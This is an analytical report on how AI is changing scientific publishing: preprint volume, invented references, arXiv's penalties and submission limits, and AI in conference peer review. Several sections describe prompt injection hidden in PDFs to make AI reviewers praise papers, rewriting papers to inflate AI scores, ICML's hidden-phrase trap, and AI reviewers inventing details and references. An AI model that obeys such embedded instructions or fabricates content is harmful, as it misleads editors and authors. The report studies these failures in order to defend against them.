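The best-known attempt to measure AI's effect on output, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier period. It uses 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (for the social sciences, law and humanities). The researchers used word frequencies to detect AI-assisted abstracts, much as Qian and colleagues did for grant proposals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which one of their abstracts looked AI-assisted. Adopters then produced 36% more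 papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them longer.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose a detector flags 30% of papers at random, and an author's output varies by chance around a steady average. By definition, the month before the first flag contains no flagged papers, so on average it has 30% fewer papers than usual, and the return to normal looks like a 43% increase. When Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got almost exactly the same rise as in their replication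 of the original result.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the problem is real, but argue that it explains only part of the increase. They identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Output rose by 17% to 25%, but there was no control group, so this includes the effects of anything else that changed over those two years. Their most cautious design gave a rise of about 7%. Neither test found an increase in data from before ChatGPT. They don't claim that AI caused the rise, since busy authors may be quicker to adopt it. A gain of 7% to 25% seems more believable than the original 36%, and it applies to the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024.

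An effect of that size would hardly be visible in total submissions. If a fifth of authors adopted AI and each wrote 15% more, the total would rise by 3%. Contaldi (2026), using only public submission counts and authors' names, found that arXiv submissions outside computer science kept growing at about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to arXiv's historical rate. The faster growth of arXiv as a whole came from the boom in AI research.

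From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their trend. The increase began within a few months of the release of models that could work for long periods on their own. Mathematics papers more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. In particle physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell slightly. This pattern is what one would expect if agents were responsible, because they can finish theoretical projects but can't build the detectors that experiments need.

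The counts can't show which papers came from agents, or whether the extra papers are good. Contaldi's own preprint is an example of the trend. He had Claude Opus 5.5 fetch the data, run the analysis and write the first draft, all in less than four hours. He estimates that the conventional route would have taken at least a working week. Nobody has peer reviewed the preprint, but other researchers can easily repeat the counts.

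### Polished prose and invented references

Good writing has become a poor guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of the writing in each abstract, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt the researchers whom AI has helped most with their English.

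Screeners can still catch some careless authors by checking whether the works they cite exist, because language models sometimes invent plausible titles. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. Their software looked for each title in two large databases, cleaned up unmatched titles and tried again, then searched Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

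Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Senior authors on the affected arXiv papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than senior authors on comparable papers. Many were therefore probably inexperienced people who trusted a tool too much.

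Existing screening stops few invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers, but they estimate that 79% of all invented references still got through screening. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the unmatched references were still there. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. A single conference had accepted more than 100 of them to its main programme or its secondary "Findings" collection.

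arXiv's moderators weren't systematically checking references, so these figures don't show what a dedicated check could achieve. Software can do most of it, but not all. Before the Google Scholar search, Zhao and colleagues still had 1.54% of references without a match. If those were spread evenly, more than a third of papers with 30 references would contain at least one, and many would be real works that the databases lacked. A journal should therefore ask the author for a link to each unmatched source before it rejects anything. This takes an honest author a few minutes. It will catch less as agents learn to check their own references, and it can't detect a real paper that doesn't support the claim, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common fault.

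### arXiv's first restrictions

arXiv began with the papers that were easiest to generate. In late 2025 its computer-science section stopped taking review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. arXiv explained that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as 404 Media reported. Formally this was not a new rule, according to The Decoder. Moderators had always had discretion over such papers and now stopped using it generously. arXiv may extend the practice to other fields.

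The rule saves moderators a great deal of reading, because they can check proof of acceptance in seconds. But it shifts the reading to journals and conferences, which are receiving more papers too. It also delays useful surveys in a field where a year-old survey may be out of date.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to have an endorsement from an established researcher. Before that, an email address at a recognised university was often enough. The change makes it harder to open new accounts in bulk, and an endorser with a reputation to lose may at least look at the paper. But it is an obstacle for people outside the usual networks, such as a student at a small college with no published colleagues. Mathematics submissions still doubled after the rule came in, though nobody knows how fast they would have grown without it.

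arXiv also requires an English translation of any paper in another language. Physics Today reported that the growth in submissions was one reason for this, along with the arrival of free translation software that was good enough.

### The one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. The penalty applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check. arXiv does not prohibit the use of AI, but its code of conduct makes every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them.

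Dietterich's examples, which FlowingData reproduces, are of two kinds: invented references and comments that the model left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to replace the numbers in a table with real ones. Awkward style or a high score from an AI detector would not be enough. This standard is sensible because anyone can see a leftover note in the manuscript, whereas AI detectors give many false positives.

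The procedure has several steps:

- A detection program, a moderator or a reader's complaint identifies a suspect paper.
- A moderator records the evidence, and the chair of the section has to confirm it independently, according to ETV Bharat (2026).
- The authors can appeal. Maruccia reports that they can do so before the ban becomes final.
- arXiv suspends them for one year, even for a first offence.
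- After that, they may have to get papers accepted by a reputable journal or conference before arXiv will post them.

Dietterich's announcement applied the last condition to all later submissions. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", depending on the offence. It typically lifts this requirement after three such papers.

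All co-authors who agreed to be on the paper normally share the blame. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts something without permission, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration and watches that person's later submissions closely. Sigurðsson said that outsiders had listed whole collaborations as co-authors without telling them.

### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that the policy can work at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he says that thousands of arXiv papers a year will contain invented references, and that staff must judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few authors, others will have little reason to change.

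A rough calculation supports him. If 3.6% of the submissions in September 2026 had contained invented references, there would have been about 1,450 cases that month. If a moderator and a section chair had each spent 20 minutes on every case, the reviews would have taken almost 1,000 hours, or about a month's work for six full-time employees, not counting appeals.

Supporters reply that the ban has a narrower target. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin says it is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of low-quality or fake papers, and that legitimate authors can appeal. Sigurðsson has said, in a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, that the additional penalties are largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from repeatedly submitting "really really egregious" material. On this view, arXiv needs a way to keep out people whose papers are obviously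 worthless, where the evidence is quick to confirm, even if it misses other offenders.

This is a good argument for banning repeat offenders, but under the announced rule one invented reference can be enough for a ban. Inexperienced authors are the most likely to have one or two, and a year without arXiv could do them lasting damage. A paper mill can try again under new names, although endorsement now makes that harder. arXiv would do better to return papers with one or two bad references for correction, and to keep suspensions for leftover instructions, long lists of invented sources and second offences.

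arXiv doesn't appear to have published the number of authors it has suspended, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it enforces the rule. Sigurðsson said in July that rejections had risen and that the number of papers held for review had risen faster, but he gave no figures. He also said that the tools for catching AI text have a short useful life, because the models change and authors adapt to arXiv's measures. Even a simple annual count of cases, appeals and reversals would help other servers decide whether to copy the policy.

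### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two new papers per calendar month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its tools. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time, and a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, as The Insider explains.

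A limit on how many papers each person can submit is easy to avoid if coauthors take turns submitting. The blog telescoper (2026), which covers astrophysics and open-access publishing, predicts that large collaborations will do this. If the limit were two papers a month per person, five colleagues whose agents write ten papers a month could submit all ten.

The limit may also target the wrong people. Dietterich says that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. But in mathematics, Contaldi attributes about two-thirds of the growth to an increase in the number of authors, from 8,267 to 13,536 in a year, and only 18% to each author writing more. Both could be right, since a few terrible papers may cause more work than hundreds of ordinary ones. But if most of the new papers come from people who submit one or two, the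 limit will not affect them. It could have affected at most 23.5% of the mathematics papers in September 2026, because only that share had an author with three or more papers that month.

The early figures are discouraging. By 23 October arXiv had received 31,672 submissions for the month, already more than the 27,692 in the whole of October 2025, and the daily rate was no lower than in September. Three weeks is too short to judge the limit, and it may still have kept some of the worst papers from reaching moderators. The number of support tickets would be a better test than submissions.

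### Papers written entirely by machines

arXiv's rules assume that a person has checked the paper. Servers, journals and conferences also have to decide what to do when an agent has done nearly all of the work. They can exclude such papers, admit them if the authors disclose how they made them, or leave them to separate venues.

Journals and preprint servers can't easily exclude machine-made papers, because nobody can reliably recognise them. In March 2025 Autoscience announced that workshops at ICLR had accepted papers by its system, Carl. The reviewers didn't know where the papers came from, and Autoscience had not arranged the test with the conference beforehand, whereas Sakana AI had done so for its own workshop paper. Autoscience withdrew the papers and said that conferences needed time to write rules. A company less interested in publicity could have kept quiet. A ban on machine-made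 papers would therefore mostly exclude people who disclose them, and it would also exclude valuable results, such as OpenAI's Lean-verified proofs.

It is also hard to say which papers a ban would cover. Contaldi's agent did nearly all the work on his preprint, but he asked the questions, reviewed the analysis, intervened about 60 times and takes responsibility for the content. The ALIFE 2026 paper is a similar case, since its human authors, according to Ha, checked and edited it thoroughly and remain responsible for its methods and claims.

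A policy of admitting papers that disclose their use of AI suits both of these. According to The Insider, arXiv already allows AI in research if the authors disclose it and the work is of scientific interest. The important part of the disclosure is a named person's statement of what they checked, since journals generally refuse to list an AI as an author and a server can't suspend a model. Contaldi's acknowledgements are a decent example, as he names the model, lists the tasks it performed and says what he did himself. Editors shouldn't desk-reject a paper for a frank disclosure, since that would penalise honesty.

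That leaves papers that nobody has checked, and there could soon be a great many. If a laboratory's agents write 50 papers a week and no person has read them, a disclosure form will not make them suitable for arXiv. A separate venue lets other agents use the results without taking up volunteer moderators' time.

### Separate venues for AI agents

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, was an early experiment in which the organisers, at Stanford University, required an AI system to be the main author of each paper and used both AI reviewers and human experts. Nobody had a reason to hide the AI's role, so the organisers could ask how much it had contributed to each stage of the research.

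Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that giving agents the roles of author and reviewer isn't enough, because the rules of human journals depend on scarce effort and lasting reputations. Agents have neither, since their operators can copy or replace them at will. He has built MoltJournal, a journal with different rules that agents use directly through software. Operators, who may be people or organisations, are accountable for their agents. They earn credits when their agents review papers adequately and spend them to submit papers, so reviewing keeps pace with submissions, as in distributed peer review for grants. Reviewers judge whether a claim is sound separately from whether it is important. The journal records which models contributed and keeps a public log of its decisions.

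The credit system handles volume better than arXiv's monthly limit does, but Törnberg acknowledges that operators might collect credits by writing superficial reviews or trade favours. Reviewers built on the same model may overlook the same error, so he wants journals to draw them from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He runs MoltJournal himself and reports no results from it.

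The Russian technology site iXBT describes the alphaXiv experiment's publishing system in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*. Agents posted each study with its code and data, criticised one another's plans and sometimes publicly withdrew a claim before publishing it. One laboratory started the Journal of Agent Research, in which agents were authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the code as well as the manuscript and reran experiments on the original data, which let them find errors they would have missed by reading only the text. Journals run by people seldom make these checks, but they could start now for research that runs entirely on a computer.

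The two AI judges in the blind comparison scored 202 of the agents' studies and a similar set of human preprints, with these average results:

| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by the evidence presented | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

One laboratory accounted for the agents' whole lead. Even without that problem, the scores would measure only the judges' preferences. A language model may favour the tidy structure and careful caveats that other language models produce, and hiding the author's identity does not remove that preference. Both judges were Gemini models, so they may share other biases too.

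AI judges also can't establish that a result is true by reading about it. A paper can look rigorous and still have a hidden fault in its data, as The AI Scientist's workshop paper did. Significance is even harder to judge, because it depends on what other researchers later do with a result. The people running the alphaXiv experiment had to sort through the studies themselves to decide which findings deserved attention.

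The experiment's organisers have published the manuscripts, code, data and reviews, so other researchers can test the judges. They could ask human specialists to score a random sample of the manuscripts, add known errors to some manuscripts to see whether the judges' scores fall, and repeat a few of the studies with new data. If the highest-scoring studies were no more likely to replicate than the lowest-scoring ones, a journal would have no reason to use such scores for screening.

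## Using AI in peer review

A paper that passes screening goes to outside experts, who judge whether its methods are sound and its results new and important. At large computer-science conferences, these reviewers also score the paper, and the authors reply to them. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then recommends a decision.

Most of the evidence on AI in peer review comes from conferences such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), because they review full papers, are willing to experiment with their own review process and badly need reviewers. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error that the organisers had planted. AI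 could therefore add to human review without being very good at finding errors.

A journal or conference can use AI to advise its reviewers, to write an additional, labelled review, to check particular facts, or to decide which papers to accept. There is fairly good evidence for using AI to advise reviewers, but poor evidence for using it to decide which papers to accept.

### Advice to reviewers

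*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial, which randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drafted suggestions. Further calls to the model merged the drafts, removed anything wrong or petty, and formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked feedback that did not meet basic standards, such as being constructive.

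The system prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed out passages that might answer their questions, and flagged rude remarks. It didn't propose new criticisms or have access to the reviewers' scores. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

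Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But this sample included only reviews where the reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions. Across all the reviews selected for feedback, length grew by an average of 14 words more than in the control group. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

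At about 50 cents per review, AI feedback is a cheap way to make some reviews clearer, and reviewers can ignore bad advice. The trial didn't show that reviews became more accurate. The system seldom corrected misunderstandings, because Thakkar and colleagues let it do so only when the misunderstanding was certain and the system could quote the paper.

NeurIPS 2026 is testing more extensive AI help. It randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with a chatbot they can use freely, or with structured assistance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Their ratings may partly reflect length, since Kim and colleagues found that area chairs at ICML gave longer reviews higher marks.

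### AAAI's extra review

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further at its 2026 conference, where every paper that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the system worked:

1. Software converted the paper into text that preserved its equations and tables, and the model received this along with the original PDF.
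2. The model went through the paper five times, examining in turn its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the evaluations and the mathematics, and search the web to compare the paper with earlier work.
3. The model combined its findings into a review, criticised that review for unsupported claims and missing details, and revised it.
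4. An automated critic checked the result, and a person looked at the problems it raised, such as ethical concerns or clues to the authors' identities.

The team first ran 30% of the papers through the five examinations and checked the output before continuing. The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. OpenAI, a sponsor, paid the cost, which was under $1 per paper. Each AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

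AAAI then invited authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews by stating how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). But respondents also found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

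The ratings are impressive, but they can't establish that the reviews were right. When an author agreed that a review identified technical errors, nobody checked whether the errors existed. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. Some may have rated the AI reviews more generously because those reviews gave no score, whereas human reviewers' scores had led to their paper's rejection.

The respondents were also self-selected. Nearly 23,000 papers received an AI review, but only 575 responses came from authors rating one. The mix of raters differed too, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than other raters do, the pooled averages exaggerate the AI's lead. Committee members preferred AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

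The survey also could not show whether the AI reviews led the conference to make better decisions. Only 14% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and there was no control group because every paper received an AI review. AAAI could have learned much more by withholding the AI review from a random half of the papers.

Biswas and colleagues ran a more objective test with planted flaws. They had a language model insert 783 flaws, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review had caught the flaw. The full system did much better than the same exercise with a single prompt:

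| Kind of flaw | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| **All** | **43%** | **64%** |

The system still missed more than a third of the flaws, including over half of those concerning significance. It had noticed some of these while examining significance but left them out of the final review. The test also didn't count false alarms. Another language model wrote the flaws, which may have made them easier for the system to spot than flaws that researchers make.

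### Reviews that resemble one another

The ICML position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI systems should not write reviews, partly because the reviews they write are too much alike. It measures similarity with the same kind of vectors that Qian and colleagues used for grant abstracts.

For 60 papers from ICLR 2026, AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more similar to one another than the human reviews were. OpenAI's GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 37% more similar to one another than human ones. Anthropic's Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers. The effect was much weaker in the reviews actually submitted to ICLR 2026, where those that a detector classified as entirely AI-generated were only 4% more similar to one another than the rest.

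Similar reviews are a problem because conferences ask several people to review each paper hoping they will notice different things. If three independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. If all three are copies of a model that always detects the same flaws, the chance stays at 40%. Similar wording doesn't prove similar judgement, but the gap widened when Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

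### How authors can fool an AI reviewer

Baumann and colleagues also object that authors can easily raise an AI reviewer's score. They gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper without new experiments. This cost about 25 cents per paper. AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model.

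Most of the changes were to style, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". The more substantial additions were mainly interpretations that the results didn't support. Part of the gain might be deserved, since clear writing helps any reader, but a reviewer should mark a paper down for unsupported interpretations. An increase of 0.45 would matter most to papers close to the acceptance threshold. The method doesn't break any current conference rule, because authors may use AI to improve their writing.

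Some authors have hidden instructions in their PDFs that tell an AI reviewer to praise the paper. ICML rejects papers if it finds such instructions, and AAAI tested its system against known attacks of this kind. AI reviewers can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers failed to detect errors, inflated their scores and described figures they had not been given. In a simulation, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers favoured papers written by AI and undervalued some work that human experts had rated well.

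These results conflict with AAAI's less than they seem to, because Baumann and colleagues tested a simpler reviewing agent, and AAAI added only one AI review per paper, with no score that could be inflated. The problems would be much worse at a conference that replaced three human reviewers with three copies of the same model, or that ranked papers by AI scores.

### Checking particular facts

AI is easier to justify when a person can quickly confirm what it finds, as with the automated checks of code and data that economists have tried. ICLR 2026 used this approach for invented references. Its software looked up the references in every submission but, according to ICLR's retrospective, raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs, who run the conference, then checked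 them all again. At least three people looked at each affected paper before ICLR rejected it, and the authors could appeal.

ICLR's check for invented references was a working procedure rather than a trial, and ICLR doesn't say how often the software was wrong. People can verify whether a reference exists, so the human check should correct most of the software's mistakes, but it can't catch invented references that the software missed. NeurIPS 2024 tested a related tool that compared papers with the conference's checklist for authors. Baumann and colleagues report that the tool was helpful but easy to game.

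### Letting AI decide

AAAI and ICML leave decisions to people, so most evidence on AI as a judge comes from comparing its verdicts with human decisions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review* (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, three sentences of instruction and asked it to judge papers from two finance meetings. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The prediction depended entirely on the model's ratings of correctness and exposition, with its ratings of originality and significance adding nothing even when it received a guide with instructions to weigh importance.

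Current models may do better than GPT-4o, but AAAI's respondents made the same complaint about a newer system. The most common criticism in their written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Those qualities decide which competent papers get accepted, and they will matter more as agents make competent papers easier to produce.

Baumann and colleagues compared the scores in AI-generated and human reviews of 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper has the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. This gap probably overstates the human advantage, because most papers had more human than AI reviews, and averaging several scores removes some of the noise. ICLR also told area chairs which reviews looked AI-generated, so the chairs may have given those reviews less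 weight.

The verdict also depends heavily on which model a venue uses. *No. 032* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) summarises an October 2026 preprint in which four models reviewed 200 papers that *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers. Another did so for all of them, which gives an editor no help in choosing between papers. When the researchers planted a flaw in each paper, the models caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

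*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found similar differences among models that reviewed the same 150 papers. When the papers came with a statement that the authors had used no AI, Google's Gemini Pro rated 99% of them a weak accept or better, and Claude Sonnet only 17%. Yet when asked only for a rating, Sonnet changed its rating on a second reading in just 6% of cases. Consistency is therefore a poor reason to trust an AI reviewer, because a reviewer can be consistently too harsh.

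A conference could correct for AI reviewers' harshness by ranking papers and accepting the top quarter, but which papers got in would depend on the model used. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, different AI reviewers agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.49 between their scores, and the correlation between AI and human scores was 0.15. Human decisions also depend on who reviews the paper, since two independent committees at NeurIPS 2014 disagreed on about a quarter of papers. But a single AI judge would apply the same biases to every submission, and authors could learn to write papers that it scores highly.

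### ICML's two policies

Reviewers can also use AI on their own initiative, whether or not the venue wants them to. ICML 2025 banned all such use. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers ran two surveys of past reviewers, which received 150 and 74 replies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. About 40% said they would struggle, or might stop reviewing, without AI help with their writing.

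ICML therefore adopted two policies. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish a review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. ICML also limited Policy B to tools that don't train on the submitted text and that restrict how long they keep it.

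Authors could insist on Policy A, the ban, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Those who insisted on it and also served as reviewers had to be willing to follow it themselves. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A, so everyone under the ban had agreed to it, except for a few late recruits.

To catch violations, ICML hid instructions in the PDF of each paper, as cheating authors do. The instructions told any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. Software drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked that the reviewer hadn't simply noticed the instructions and mentioned them. ICML estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews.

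ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. Different copies of its announcement connect this number with either 506 or 398 reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, corrected the original version on 26 March 2026, and the figures now fit together as follows:

- 795 Policy A reviews contained the hidden phrases.
- 506 people wrote those reviews.
- 398 of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors whom a submission had nominated to review in return for its own review. ICML rejected the 497 submissions that had nominated them.
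- The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so no paper was rejected on their account.

The original post had wrongly attributed the 497 rejections to all 506. ICML also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

The penalty was severe for coauthors, who lost a paper because of a review they hadn't written. But each team had chosen its reviewer, and the reviewer had accepted a clear rule. The evidence was also much stronger than any AI detector could provide. A milder penalty would bar the offender from submitting the following year and let the coauthors' paper continue.

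ICML's hidden instructions caught only the most careless offenders, who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer into the review. A reviewer can avoid detection by removing the instructions or rewriting the text. The 506 reviewers caught were about 5% of those under Policy A. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues that excluded people ICML had caught, 22.5% of Policy A reviewers said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of Policy B reviewers admitted to at least one prohibited use. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed. Some respondents called the hidden instructions "already obsolete", so the next conference will probably catch fewer people this way.

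ICML also tested whether the policy affected decisions. Kim and colleagues, some of whom ran the conference, randomly selected 10% of the papers whose authors allowed Policy B and moved them to Policy A. Acceptance rates were 27.0% under Policy A and 26.5% under Policy B, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer.

Letting reviewers use AI for limited purposes is unlikely to change which papers a conference accepts, judging by ICML's experiment. The experiment is weaker evidence about reviews written largely by AI, because the policies changed the writing less than one might expect. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban on AI and 35% under Policy B, which allowed limited use.

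### How ICLR handled AI-written reviews

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs then considered this along with other signs of a poor review, such as extreme brevity. ICLR planned to drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote bad reviews, whether or not they had used AI.

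ICLR's approach tolerates detector errors better than ICML's could, because a false alarm only leads an area chair to read a review more closely. But it did little to discourage AI use. According to the detector labels that Baumann and colleagues used, 21% of the reviews were AI-generated. ICLR's rule is more practical for a venue that mainly wants good reviews, but a venue that has promised authors that no AI will read their work needs something like ICML's.

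Policies on AI use in peer review vary between research communities, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which collected the policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026. A researcher who reviews for several venues may have to follow different rules for each. Uncertainty about the rules was one of the main reasons reviewers broke them at ICML, so journals and conferences should print the permitted and prohibited uses of AI on the review form.

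### Confidentiality, disclosure and responsibility

Reviewers see unpublished work, so a venue must decide which AI tools may receive it. *Overview of the AI Review System* says that AAAI's contracts prevented the supplier from storing the papers or training on them. ICML asked for similar protections but admitted it couldn't check which tools reviewers used. Some of its reviewers suggested that the conference provide an approved tool and log its use. This seems the best solution, because it protects the papers, gives every reviewer the same help and shows the organisers how reviewers use the tool.

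Each extra system with access to submissions is another place where they can leak. During ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the platform that handles the conference's submissions, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Threats and attempts at collusion followed, and ICLR had to reset scores and reassign area chairs.

Authors should know when AI has reviewed their work, and AAAI's label is a simple way to tell them. Baumann and colleagues also want organisers to publish the model version and instructions so that outsiders can look for bias. But authors could use the same information to tune their papers. To limit this, a venue could publish the instructions after the decisions and change them before the next round.

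A person should sign every review and answer for all of it, as ICML requires. This is difficult in practice, since only 83% of reviewers who had used language models told Kim and colleagues that they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. Nobody signs an official AI review. AAAI made senior committee members responsible for removing harmful content, but a venue should also name someone who must respond when authors show that an AI review is wrong.

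### Testing a system with planted errors

AAAI tried its system on specially written papers with mathematical and logical errors before using it. A journal could run a fuller test in its own field:

1. Collect papers that the model could not have seen in training, with their authors' permission.
2. Ask specialists to plant one error in each paper, such as a wrong sign in a proof, test data that also appear in the training data, or a conclusion stronger than the results.
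3. Include the unaltered papers to count false alarms.
4. Include versions that an AI has rewritten for style, to see whether the reviews become kinder.
5. Give some of the same papers to human reviewers for comparison.

A test with 200 planted errors would measure a detection rate of around 60% to within about seven percentage points. False alarms matter just as much. If 1,000 of 10,000 submissions contained a serious error, and the system caught 64% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the sound papers, editors would receive 640 correct warnings and 900 false ones. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 35% for current error-checking tools, which would mean 3,150 false warnings. A system like that might still help authors check their own drafts, but reviewers would soon learn to ignore it.

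### When to stop using it

A venue should decide in advance what would make it switch off its AI review system, because organisers under pressure to finish thousands of reviews will be reluctant to do so later. Reasonable triggers would be the system detecting a smaller share of errors than in the original test, a rise in the number of AI criticisms that authors successfully rebut, or evidence that hidden instructions in papers are influencing the reviews. Planting errors in a few volunteers' papers during the review period would reveal a drop in the detection rate early.

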